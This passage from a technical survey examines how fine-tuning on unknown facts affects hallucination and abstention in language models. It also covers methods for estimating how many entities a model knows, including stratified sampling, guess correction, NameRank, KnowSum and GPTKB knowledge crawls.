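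Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the model learned a million new places with realistic names. When the new places had codes for names, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points at any scale, although the model learned the new facts equally well. Names that mixed real fragments with random characters caused an intermediate drop. These results suggest that learning about a new entity disturbs what the model has stored about entities with similar names. A simple lack of space is a less likely explanation, because the model learned a million coded places with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

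Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of this damage by adding a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version of the model. The drop shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. But they tested only questions that the model could originally answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning also encourages guessing about things the model never knew.

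A model cannot easily connect an unfamiliar question with its correct answer, but it can learn what kind of answer such questions usually have. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. In one version of their multiple-choice training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the fine-tuned model moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. On familiar questions, it still favoured the correct letter.

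A model can learn to abstain through the same mechanism. Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model then abstained more often on new questions that were less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

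Rewards had a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, the model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained when that penalty was removed. Theory predicts this change, since without the penalty, answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

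Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling the unknown facts in a fine-tuning set where half the facts were unknown. With the original answers and long training, the model got 38.8% of test questions right and 61.2% wrong. With "I don't know" in place of the unknown answers, it answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which means about 34% of all questions were answered correctly, 21% were answered wrongly and 44% were abstentions. The conditional hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, fell from 100% to about 32%, while accuracy fell by only about 4 points.

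Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found that examples of abstention can fail if the other examples go beyond the model's knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on three versions of a set of general-purpose instructions. Each had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers the model could already recall. The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people:

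| Known claims in training answers | Biographies declined | True claims as a share of those made | Number of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The comparison is good evidence that training on unknown facts encourages guessing, because the training data for all three versions of the model contained the same number of refusals. Making half the claims unknown did nearly as much harm as making all of them unknown, so the effect was not gradual. However, the comparison covers only one model, and the training answers for the first version were somewhat longer.

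Caution had a drawback, as the last column shows. In a separate test, half the questions involved made-up concepts. A model fine-tuned with the full method, which removes claims the model cannot recall, declined 66% of those questions, compared with 44% after ordinary fine-tuning. But 29% of its refusals were to questions that had answers, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### From small models to released ones

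The percentages in these experiments do not carry over to released models. Hron and colleagues trained models of at most 1.6 billion parameters on data that gave each fact in a single form. Ordinary text repeats well-known facts in many wordings and barely mentions obscure ones, so a released model may have learned the facts about one person thoroughly and those about another only weakly.

Synthetic biographies also remove clues that real entities provide. When researchers assign attributes at random, a name gives no hint of a birthplace, and people left out of the training data have the same kinds of names as those included. A real name may suggest a nationality, and an obscure company's name may look unlike a famous one's. Such clues could help a model guess correctly or recognise that it should abstain, and a synthetic test cannot show which effect is larger.

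Released models also go through several further stages of training, which can change how often they abstain. Becker and colleagues asked three successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B to write the same 500 biographies. The model declined to write 9 of them after fine-tuning, 200 after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 229 after reinforcement learning. The number of true claims in the biographies it did write changed much less, from 4,638 to 5,230 and then 4,860.

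## Estimating coverage by questioning a sample of entities

A model may have room for facts about millions of entities, but only testing can show how many it knows. Asking about all 118 million entities in Wikidata is impractical, so testers ask the model about a sample and scale up the results, as pollsters do with voters. Most entities are obscure, so a small error in the estimated share of obscure entities the model knows produces a large error in the total.

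### The procedure

1. Choose a population, such as every title in IMDb, and get a complete list of it.
2. Sort the list by popularity and divide it into groups, called strata.
3. Draw entities at random from each stratum.
4. Ask the model several questions about each of these entities, and let it abstain.
5. Apply a fixed rule for what counts as knowing an entity, such as three correct answers out of four.
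6. Correct the share of entities that pass the rule for lucky guesses.
7. Multiply each stratum's corrected share by the number of entities in it, and add up the results.

If stratum i contains Nᵢ entities and the model knows a share kᵢ of them, the model's coverage is the sum of Nᵢkᵢ over all strata.

Suppose a population has 10,000 popular entities (the head), 100,000 moderately popular ones (the middle) and 10 million obscure ones (the tail). A random sample of 3,000 from the whole list would include only about 3 head entities and 30 middle ones. Drawing 1,000 from each stratum avoids this. Before any correction for guessing, the results might be:

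| Stratum | Entities | Share passing the rule | Estimated number known | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 90 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 40% | 40,000 | 1,500 |
| Tail | 10,000,000 | 0.5% | 50,000 | 22,300 |
| Total | 10,110,000 | 1% | 99,000 | 22,400 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to random sampling. For a large stratum it is about N√(k(1 − k)/n), where n is the number of entities sampled. Nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from the tail, where the estimate of 50,000 known entities is based on five passes in a sample of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 16,000 to 116,000.

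### Correcting for lucky guesses

Let c be the chance that an entity passes the rule when the model doesn't know it. The model passes on the share k that it knows and, by luck, on a fraction c of the remaining 1 − k. The observed share is therefore k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

k = (observed share − c)/(1 − c).

*CLADE* (2026) reports a test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to pick which of five diseases went with a drug. When the drug's Wikipedia article did not name the answer, the model chose correctly 25.1% of the time. Random picks would succeed 20% of the time, so the share corrected for guessing is 5.1/80, or 6.4%. With about 1,600 facts in this group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 9%. The formula also assumes that a model without the fact chooses evenly. A model that favours common diseases can beat 20% without knowing anything about the drug if those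 diseases are more often the right answer.

In the earlier example, suppose c is 0.3%. The head and middle hardly change, but the tail share falls from 0.5% to (0.5% − 0.3%)/(1 − 0.3%), or about 0.2%. This reduces the estimated number of known tail entities from 50,000 to about 20,000, and the total from 99,000 to about 69,000. The standard error for the tail stays at about 22,000, which is now larger than the tail estimate. An error of 0.1 percentage points in c would change the total by 10,000.

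Asking several questions about each entity makes the model less likely to pass by guessing. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, two independent guesses are both right only 0.25% of the time. But guesses about an entity are often not independent. For example, a Hungarian-looking surname is a clue to nationality, native language and birthplace. Requiring every answer to be right also excludes entities that the model knows fairly well. If it has an 80% chance of recalling each of four independent facts, it gets all four right only 41% of the time.

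One way to estimate c is to mark the model's answers about each entity against the correct answers for a different entity of the same kind, so that any matches are coincidences. This method accounts for the benefit of always giving the most common answer, but not for guesses based on clues in the entity's name.

Mistakes in marking have the same effect as lucky guesses. When Sun and colleagues checked 840 automatically marked answers by hand, they agreed with 98% of the marks, which is accurate enough for most comparisons between models. But if a quarter of the remaining 2% were wrong answers marked as right, they would make up 0.5% of all answers, equal to the share of tail entities that passed in the example.

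### Getting a better estimate of the tail

For a fixed number of sampled entities, the estimated total is most precise when each stratum's sample size is proportional to N√(k(1 − k)). In the example, about 93% of the sampled entities should therefore come from the tail. With 3,000 entities, this allocation would cut the standard error of the total from 22,400 to about 13,800. Reducing the tail's standard error to 5,000 would take about 20,000 tail entities, each with several questions.

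Researchers can also split the tail by popularity. If all 50,000 known tail entities are among the most popular million, the model knows 5% of that million, and a sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of about 6,900 entities. But even if the model fails on all 1,000 entities sampled from the other 9 million, the 95% confidence limit is still about 0.3% of them, or 27,000 known entities. Researchers can instead predict coverage from a model's size, as in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, or from the number of documents about a topic, but those predictions need their own assumptions.

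Comparing how many entities two models know is easier than estimating either number, because if both models answer questions about the same entities, an unusually easy sample raises both scores. Researchers testing whether coverage affects hallucination mainly need to know how much more one model knows than another, and they can learn this from separate scores for each stratum, without a reliable total.

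### Results from popularity-graded tests

Early tests of this kind provide most of what is needed to estimate how many entities a model knows, although they were not designed for that purpose. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata triples with 16 types of relation. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the subjects with the fewest page views. On those 4,000, open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. The researchers concluded that larger models mostly gained knowledge of popular entities.

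The 19% probably overestimates what GPT-3 knew, because some answers are easy to guess. For example, accuracy on questions about countries was high and showed no trend with page views. The marking was also lenient, since a reply counted as correct if any part of it matched an accepted answer.

*Head-to-Tail* has 18,171 questions, split about equally among head, middle and tail entities. Sun and colleagues tested 16 models. GPT-4 did best, correctly answering 40.3% of the questions about head entities, 33.4% about middle entities and 19.0% about tail entities. Llama 2 70B answered 16.2%, 13.2% and 6.1% correctly.

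GPT-4 correctly answered 59.3% of the IMDb questions about the head, 55.0% about the middle and 10.9% about the tail. Multiplying these rates by the number of titles and people in each stratum gives estimates of about 21,000, 50,000 and 1.6 million known entities, so the tail supplies 96% of the total. GPT-4 is unlikely to have known 1.6 million obscure titles and people. The test did not require several correct answers per entity, and some answers are easy to guess. For example, one question asks for a person's profession, and "actor" will often be right. If 5% of the tail questions were guessable, the tail estimate would fall to about 900,000.

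The estimate also depends on the prompt. Sun and colleagues normally included a worked example on an unrelated topic. When they replaced it with an example of the same kind of question, ChatGPT's accuracy on tail entities rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, which would increase an estimate of its tail coverage by 60%. Wrong answers also rose, from 10.5% to 20.2% of the tail questions, so the conditional hallucination rate doubled from about 12% to 24%, although the model had not changed.

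*Head-to-Tail* also shows how conditional rates vary with popularity within a single model. Calculated from the published scores, they are:

| Model | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36% | 38% | 41% |

When GPT-4 could not answer a question correctly, it was more likely to abstain if the entity was obscure, so it was more likely to hallucinate if the entity was fairly well known. Llama 2 was slightly less likely to abstain when the entity was obscure. Sun and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from how the models assess their own confidence.

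These scores are now out of date. In a 2026 test called WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. GPT-5 had stored 98.4% of the facts from the popular pages and 90.7% of those from the obscure ones. Without reasoning first, it could recall 77.8% and 52.9% of the stored facts, or about 77% and 48% of all the facts in each group. When it reasoned before answering, it could recall about 92% and 72% of all the facts. Letting GPT-5 reason would therefore raise an estimate of its coverage of obscure pages by half.

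The 19% and 72% figures were measured on different tails, so the difference between them does not show progress. Calderon and colleagues' four-question rule is stricter than the rules in the earlier tests, but they also picked easier material. Starting from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, they selected 5,000 candidate facts and kept 2,150, dropping any with a question that was ambiguous or had several answers. Even the least-viewed pages cover subjects that someone considered worth an article, whereas most Wikidata entities have no article in the English Wikipedia. Multiplying 72% by the size of Wikidata's tail therefore would not give a valid estimate of how many of those entities a model knows.

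### How the form of the question changes the count

Models often recognise a correct answer that they cannot produce. The WikiProfile test asked GPT-5 questions that reversed the source article's order, such as which band first played at a given venue. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 answered 74.0% of these questions correctly, and 90.7% when it could choose from four options.

Random letter choices explain little of this gap. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times, shuffled the options each time and required a majority of correct answers. A model picking letters at random would pass at most about 3% of the time, compared with 25% if each question were asked once. A model could still pass by repeating the same correct guess, so some of the extra answers may still be guesses.

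Asking a model whether it knows something is less reliable still. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ERBench*, needed to establish which entities each of six models knew before testing them. They took about 1,500 entities from each of five databases and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model knew a certain film and whether a named person directed it. An entity counted as known if the model answered yes throughout. One version of the check put everything into a single prompt. The other asked each question separately and covered a different set of details. The counts for two of the databases were:

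| Model | Films, single prompt | Films, separate prompts | Airports, single prompt | Airports, separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,352 | 1,338 | 1,293 | 844 |
| GPT-4 | 1,266 | 1,358 | 636 | 91 |
| Gemini Pro | 1,020 | 1,203 | 1,208 | 472 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 656 | 960 | 574 | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 390 | 642 | 1,011 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 426 | 1,284 | 1,496 | 1,390 |

The strongest models' counts are fairly stable across the two checks for films, which are mostly well documented, but not for airports. GPT-4 "knew" 42% of the airports under one check and 6% under the other, which asked about each airport's code, latitude, longitude and country. Part of the drop therefore reflects harder questions.

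Mistral claimed to know 1,390 of the 1,500 airports, more than any other model, mostly because it tended to answer yes whether or not it knew the airport. Oh and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions that asked which of four statements about an airport was false. Mistral got 13% right on the airports it had claimed to know, while random guessing would get 25%. On all 1,500 airports, GPT-4 got 76% right and Mistral 12%.

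The 76% isn't a good measure of GPT-4's coverage either, because a model can spot a false statement that contradicts another option without having heard of the airport. In one question, the latitude and longitude place the airport in Chile, but another option gives its country as the United States. GPT-4's explanations included the correct value for the false detail in only 44% of cases. The estimate of coverage for the same model and list of airports could therefore be 6%, 42%, 44% or 76%.

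In the original yes-or-no check, the correct answer was always yes, so a model that agreed with everything got full marks. Testers could fix this by adding questions with false details and applying the guess correction, with c as the share of entities for which the model accepts a false description. If a model accepts 93% of true descriptions and 90% of false ones, the corrected share is 30%.

Self-reports also change when a model's knowledge probably hasn't changed much. GPT-3.5 answered that it knew 1,068 of 1,500 songs, but only 313 after Oh and colleagues fine-tuned it on data about 3,000 footballers. The fine-tuning may have disrupted some of its knowledge of music, but most of the drop more likely came from a change in how readily the model answered yes.

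### Name-recognition projects

In 2026, several projects tried to measure which people and things language models recognize. They provide useful informal evidence, but none estimates coverage of a whole population of entities.

*In the Weights*, a website by former OpenAI employees Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson, queries several models about a person without web search and combines the results into a strength score. According to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*, the highest score was 996, for names such as Mozart and Taylor Swift, while two of the outlet's own journalists scored 175 and 262. Flynn and Dimson warn that models can invent biographical details, and that misspelt or common names lower the results.

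*Who's in the weights?* used the site to look up 291 people, from famous to obscure. Each of 13 models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 that it knew the person. Each model's average confidence varied widely, from about 18 for one model to about 90 for another. The models agreed more on how to rank the people, with a typical correlation of about 0.65 between two models' rankings, although the smallest model's ranking barely correlated with the others. People with more Wikipedia page views generally scored higher, but the relationship was loose, and some people with few views scored high.

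These are statements of confidence, and a model can be confident about someone it has never encountered. NameRank, a larger project, requires evidence of knowledge. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, gave 36 models the names of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, each with a short description such as a job and employer. They asked each model what it knew about each entity and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. Another model judged the replies, and counted a reply as recognition only if it contained a specific true fact that nobody could guess or work out from the description. An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that recognised it.

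Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12 on average, so about 4 of the 36 models recognised a typical medallist. Working researchers averaged 0.40, open-source software projects 0.87 and named machine-learning methods 0.92. To check for guessing and lenient judging, Li and Shi included invented entities. Invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less, but invented papers scored 0.06 because their titles revealed their topics. An error of 0.02 hardly matters when the real score is 0.40, but it is far too large for estimating how many obscure entities a model knows if it knows only 0.5% of them.

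The models agreed fairly well about who was recognisable. Differences between entities explained 56% of the variation in the verdicts, and differences between models only 9%. *Who's in the weights?*, however, found that average confidence varied very widely between models. The two projects used different models and names, but we would expect this contrast if models differ more in how readily they claim knowledge than in how much they have.

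Li and Shi also tested self-reports by asking models which of two entities they recognised better. The overall ranking had a correlation of about 0.83 with the measured one. But each model's ranking followed general fame (a correlation of about 0.6) and had almost no relation to its own record on the entities it had shown it knew. The rankings from three companies' models were also closer to each other than to the measured results. Asking a model what it knows may therefore produce a reasonable list of famous entities, but it won't reveal that model's particular gaps.

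NameRank's results warrant caution for several reasons. Li and Shi chose groups that interested them, such as medallists, AI companies and authors of technical reports, so an average over their list does not describe any natural population. When they had GPT-5.1 judge the replies instead, the groups stayed in the same order but scored lower. They also state that an AI coding agent did the planning, programming, experiments and writing under their direction. *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, a larger study by Liu, Elekes and colleagues, tested models from 2024 on 100,000 physicists listed in the research database OpenAlex. It also found uneven recognition, which rose with citations and differed by gender and region.

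NameRank's rule for recognition is also loose, because the model can offer any fact about the entity, and one is enough. Li and Shi prefer this because a single fixed question would fail to credit a model that knows something else about the entity. Their argument is fair if the aim is to find out whether a model recognizes a name at all, but someone who asks for a date of birth is not helped by a model that can only name the person's employer. Researchers who label entities as known or unknown to study what happens inside a model face the same choice.

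*A NameRank Case Study of Jarrett Ye and FSRS* shows how unevenly models can know closely related things. Ye created FSRS, an algorithm for scheduling flashcards. Of 37 models, 31 recognised the algorithm but only 14 recognised Ye. When the prompt mentioned that he had created FSRS, 28 recognised him. This may be unusual, since Li and Shi had found no average benefit from such hints in 11 other cases. But it means that even a recognition score can depend heavily on the description given with the name.

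Familiarity with an entity helps a model answer questions, but only moderately. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) had three recent models, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, write what they knew about an entity from memory and then check their claims using web search. It compared the resulting familiarity scores with each model's answers to 300 questions. When one correctly answered question and one incorrectly answered question are picked at random, the correctly answered one involves the more familiar entity 60–71% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The relationship is weak partly because the questions start from the entity but may require facts about several others.

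## Estimating coverage by having the model list what it knows

Sampling requires a list of entities and cannot reveal knowledge of anything missing from it. Researchers can instead ask a model open questions and count the entities it names. Giordano and Razniewski call what a model brings up this way its stated knowledge. The count omits much of what models know, because they name famous things repeatedly and rarely get to obscure ones. It also includes things they name that don't exist.

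### Predicting what the model has not yet named

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, deal with the first weakness by borrowing a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Their procedure, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Give the model the same prompt many times. Li and colleagues planned 30,000 requests for 20 mathematical theorems each, and 3,000 requests for 50 human diseases each.
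2. Discard every name that does not match an outside source. For theorems, the sources were Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites.
3. Merge synonyms, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count the items that appear exactly once (n₁), exactly twice (n₂), exactly three times (n₃) and so on.
5. Use these counts to predict how many new items further replies would contain, and add them to the items already seen.

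Suppose 100 items appear once, 40 appear twice, 20 appear three times and none appear more often. If the tester doubles the number of replies, the simplest formula predicts

n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − … = 100 − 40 + 20 = 80 new items.

To see where the formula comes from, take an item that appears λ times in an average batch of replies. If its appearances are random and independent, the chance that it is absent from the first batch is e^(−λ), and the chance that it appears in the second is 1 − e^(−λ). Multiplying the two and expanding the second factor gives

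e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …).

The first term is the probability that the item appears exactly once in a batch, the second is the probability that it appears exactly twice, and so on, with alternating signs. Summing each probability over all items gives the expected values of n₁, n₂ and n₃. The result is a number of items, not a probability like the missing mass.

For t further batches, the formula becomes tn₁ − t²n₂ + t³n₃ − …. Li and colleagues set t to 100, which in the example gives 10,000 − 400,000 + 20,000,000, or about 19.6 million new items. One more item seen three times would add another million. The formula is right on average, but chance variation in the counts makes it useless for predicting many batches ahead.

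The smoothed Good–Turing estimator solves this by shrinking the later terms and using only the first k of them:

new items ≈ h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ, with hₛ = −(−t)ˢ × P(B ≥ s).

Here B is the number of successes in k independent trials, each with a 1/(t + 1) chance of success. With t = 100 and k = 8, the weights on n₁, n₂ and n₃ are about 7.7, −26.4 and 52.4. In the example, the estimate is now about 757 new items, and one more item seen three times would raise it by only about 52.

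This stability introduces some bias, and the result can depend on k. In the example, k = 6 gives 386 new items and k = 10 gives 1,485. Li and colleagues chose k separately for each model by hiding part of the data and checking how well each value predicted it. They found that their estimates varied little with k and the predictions closely matched the hidden data. But they extrapolated by at most three times the observed data in those checks, and by 100 times in the published estimates.

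Li and colleagues also observed that the estimates grew little beyond about t = 80. For a fixed k, the formula guarantees that the estimates level off as t grows. With k = 8, the first three weights approach 8, −28 and 56, so the estimate in the example approaches 800. The levelling-off is therefore not evidence that a model is running out of theorems.

### Whether KnowSum measures knowledge or variety

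Li and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 to early 2025. The table gives their results for items with "theorem" in the name. It also includes the number of usable names each model supplied, calculated from the published frequencies of its most common answers, and the results of a test on an unrelated subject.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Usable names supplied | Estimated "dream jobs" |
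|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 488,000 | 1,487 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 429,000 | 3,386 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 17,000 | 1,093 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 536,000 | 1,680 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 95,000 | 2,094 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 545,000 | 560 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 461,000 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 570,000 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 92,000 | 543 |

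Li and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o but had a lower estimated total, which fits the expectation that GPT-4o knows more. The rest of the ranking is much harder to believe, because it implies that Llama 3 3B, a very small model, knows more theorems than GPT-4o and over six times as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Differences in how much the models vary their replies are a better explanation. DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem 29,982 times, so it was giving nearly the same list in every reply. A model that does this may know thousands of other theorems, but the method can't detect them because a fixed list produces few items that appear only once or twice.

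The last column supports this explanation. Li and colleagues also used their formula to measure diversity, in one test by asking each model 1,000 times what job a language model might dream of having. The question has no correct answer and requires no knowledge of entities. DeepSeek-V3 gave only 7 distinct answers and Gemini only 3. The three models with the lowest theorem totals also have the three lowest dream-job totals, and the rank correlation across all nine models is about 0.75. The correlation is only about 0.37 for a second open-ended task, describing a use for language models, mainly because Claude's answers varied widely. Nine models are too few to establish a precise relationship.

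The estimates also change with settings that don't affect what a model knows. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Asking for 20 theorems per reply instead of 10 also increased both, as did giving clearer instructions.

The models probably did not all receive the same number of queries. Li and colleagues state that each received 30,000 requests for theorems, but three well-known theorems each appear exactly 4,994 times in Claude's results and none appears more than 5,008 times, which suggests that Claude gave only about 5,000 replies. Since t multiplies the number of replies already collected, Claude's estimated total for theorems would then be a projection over about 500,000 further replies, and GPT-4o's over 3 million. Claude also seems to have received fewer requests for diseases than the 3,000 planned, since the diseases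 it listed most often each appear about 1,086 times.

This probably isn't the main reason for Claude's low score, because DeepSeek-V3 supplied six times as many usable names as Claude but showed only 28 more theorems. Mistral showed 753 theorems in 17,000 usable names.

Some of the estimates contradict each other. Diseases of particular parts of the body are a subset of all human diseases, but Mistral's estimated total is 1,723 for the subset and 1,276 for the whole. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini have higher estimated totals for theorems alone than for a group that also includes laws and formulas. The errors in these totals must therefore be large enough to reverse many of the comparisons between models.

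Mistakes in checking and merging names add to the problem. Mistral's results include "List of Theorems", which appeared 574 times, as a theorem. A rare alternative name that isn't merged distorts the estimate more than a common one, because it is counted in n₁. With k = 8, it adds one to the number of items seen and nearly eight to the number predicted.

KnowSum predicts reasonably well how many more correct names a model will produce if someone keeps using the same prompt for a while. Coverage, however, means answering questions correctly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it. Their reference sources contain 2,558 items called theorems, so testers could instead ask every model about a random sample of those. A model's repetition would then not affect the result.

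### Crawling from one entity to the next

A crawl avoids the repetition by changing the question each time. The tester asks for facts about one entity, then asks about each entity named in the reply, and so on. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used this method to build GPTKB, a database of facts drawn entirely from GPT-4o mini. They started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

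The researchers prompted the model for facts as triples and told it to return an empty list if it did not know the subject. They also suggested how many facts to give, with more for popular subjects, because otherwise the model gave a similar number of facts for every subject. The same model then sorted the objects of the triples into named entities, which went into the queue, and other values such as dates. The researchers stopped after ten layers. The first layer is the starting entity, and each later layer consists of the new entities named in the facts about the previous one. By then they had queried 5.8 million names and received facts for 2.9 million of them.

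Two later versions used newer models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1 to the same depth. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, which used GPT-5.1 to supply facts and the cheaper GPT-5 mini to recognise entities and merge duplicates.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
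|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| End of the crawl | layer 10 | layer 10 | after about 1 million entities |
| Entities counted | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Facts | 101 million | 100 million | 38 million |
| Entities found in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |
| Sampled facts judged true | 31% | about 75% | about 93% |
| Cost of queries | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

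The drop from 6.1 million entities for GPT-4.1 to 1.6 million for GPT-5.1 does not mean that GPT-5.1 knows less. The 2.0 crawl covered about 1 million entities, a round number that suggests a chosen limit. It took 70 days because merging duplicates during the crawl slowed it. The two totals also count different things. The 6.1 million includes only entities for which GPT-4.1 supplied facts, while the 1.6 million includes about 600,000 that GPT-5.1 mentioned in replies about something else and that the crawl had not yet reached.

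GPTKB 2.0 also treats names differently. The earlier versions largely identified an entity by its name, so the first GPTKB contains "Elbe", "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and other variants as separate entities. This approach also merges different things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity a short description and uses it, together with the fact in which the name appeared, to decide whether the entity is new. This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities while keeping apart, for example, 309 university departments called "Faculty of Law". Using names alone would have given the eurozone 365 members. Merging reduced this to 30, but the actual number is 21.

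In manual checks of 100 cases each, 9% of the merges between different names were wrong, and 5% of entities still had a duplicate under a similar name.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* that duplicates inflate the GPTKB v1.5 entity count by at least 2%. They counted only cases where the database itself lists one entity as an alias of another, so the true figure is probably much higher. If v1.5 had the same ratio of names to entities as v2.0, its 6.1 million listed entities would represent only about 4.2 million distinct ones.

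The crawl can still turn up information that direct questions miss. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, it replied that it didn't "know" any, but GPTKB v1.5 contains 1.2 million entities that GPT-4.1 described as people.

### Whether a crawl ends and gives the same result twice

A crawl should eventually run out of new names if the model knows a finite number of entities and stops naming them when it reaches the limit of its knowledge. None of the full GPTKB crawls reached that point, so *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) ran small crawls, each on one topic: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the German stock index DAX 40.

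With GPT-4.1 mini, all ten runs on each topic ended by themselves. The average run found about 1,670 entities for Babylon, 163 for the series and 274 for the index. For Babylon, the researchers also tried five other models, with two runs each:

| Model | Did the runs end? | Average number of entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | yes | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | no, stopped after 96 hours | 440,000 |
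| DeepSeek-R1 | no, stopped after 96 hours | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B | no, stopped after 96 hours | 5,199 |

Llama 4 Scout listed 260 times as many entities for Babylon as GPT-4.1 mini, but this ratio does not reflect their relative knowledge. The runs that failed to end filled up with made-up Wikidata identifiers, phrases such as "section of Babylon", and entities from other subjects, including Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Teuken produced a royal name ending in "-mu-mu-mu", and each added syllable counted as a new entity.

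The language of the prompt had a similar effect. GPT-4.1 mini's runs ended on their own in seven of ten languages, but not in Italian, German or French. In Italian it kept producing longer versions of names it had already listed, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The Italian run had 11,759 entities when the researchers stopped it, while the Turkish one ended with 412.

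Among runs that ended, the number of entities was more repeatable than the entities themselves, typically varying by 12–18% between runs on the same topic. For Babylon, only a third of the names found in either of two runs appeared in both. When Giordano and Razniewski also accepted very similar names, 58% of the names in one run had a match in the other. This share was 72% for the best-documented quarter of entities and 49% for names absent from Wikidata.

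Changing the starting entity or raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made almost no difference. Temperature probably matters less here than in KnowSum because the questions keep changing.

The partial overlap shows that a single crawl misses entities the model could have named. Some, such as the ancient king Tushratta, appeared in one run but not in another because the second run never reached the entity that led to them. If each run were a random sample of the names GPT-4.1 mini can produce about Babylon, a 58% overlap would imply a total of about 2,900 (1,670 ÷ 0.58). This figure is too low because well-known entities turn up in most runs, which raises the overlap. But it also includes any invented names, because the study did not check accuracy.

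The successful runs on Babylon went about 20 layers deep, so a full crawl that stops at layer 10 has probably left many topics unfinished. Letting it run longer may not help. Giordano and Razniewski warn that a full crawl could go on forever if the model keeps inventing names on even one topic.

### How invented entities enter the count

A crawl counts an entity as known if the model returns facts about it, so the count depends on how often the model abstains. GPT-4o mini returned an empty list for half of the 5.8 million names in its crawl. If it had made up facts for those names instead, the count would have doubled without any increase in knowledge.

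Inventions also multiply. When a model describes an invented entity, its reply may name other invented entities, and the crawl then asks about those. Suppose each invented entity leads, on average, to m new ones that the model also describes. One invention then produces a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

invented entities, as long as m is below 1. The total is 2 if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. This simple model would explain why some of the Babylon crawls ended within hours while others showed no sign of stopping. A modest difference in how readily two models describe things that don't exist can produce an enormous difference in the number of entities they appear to know.

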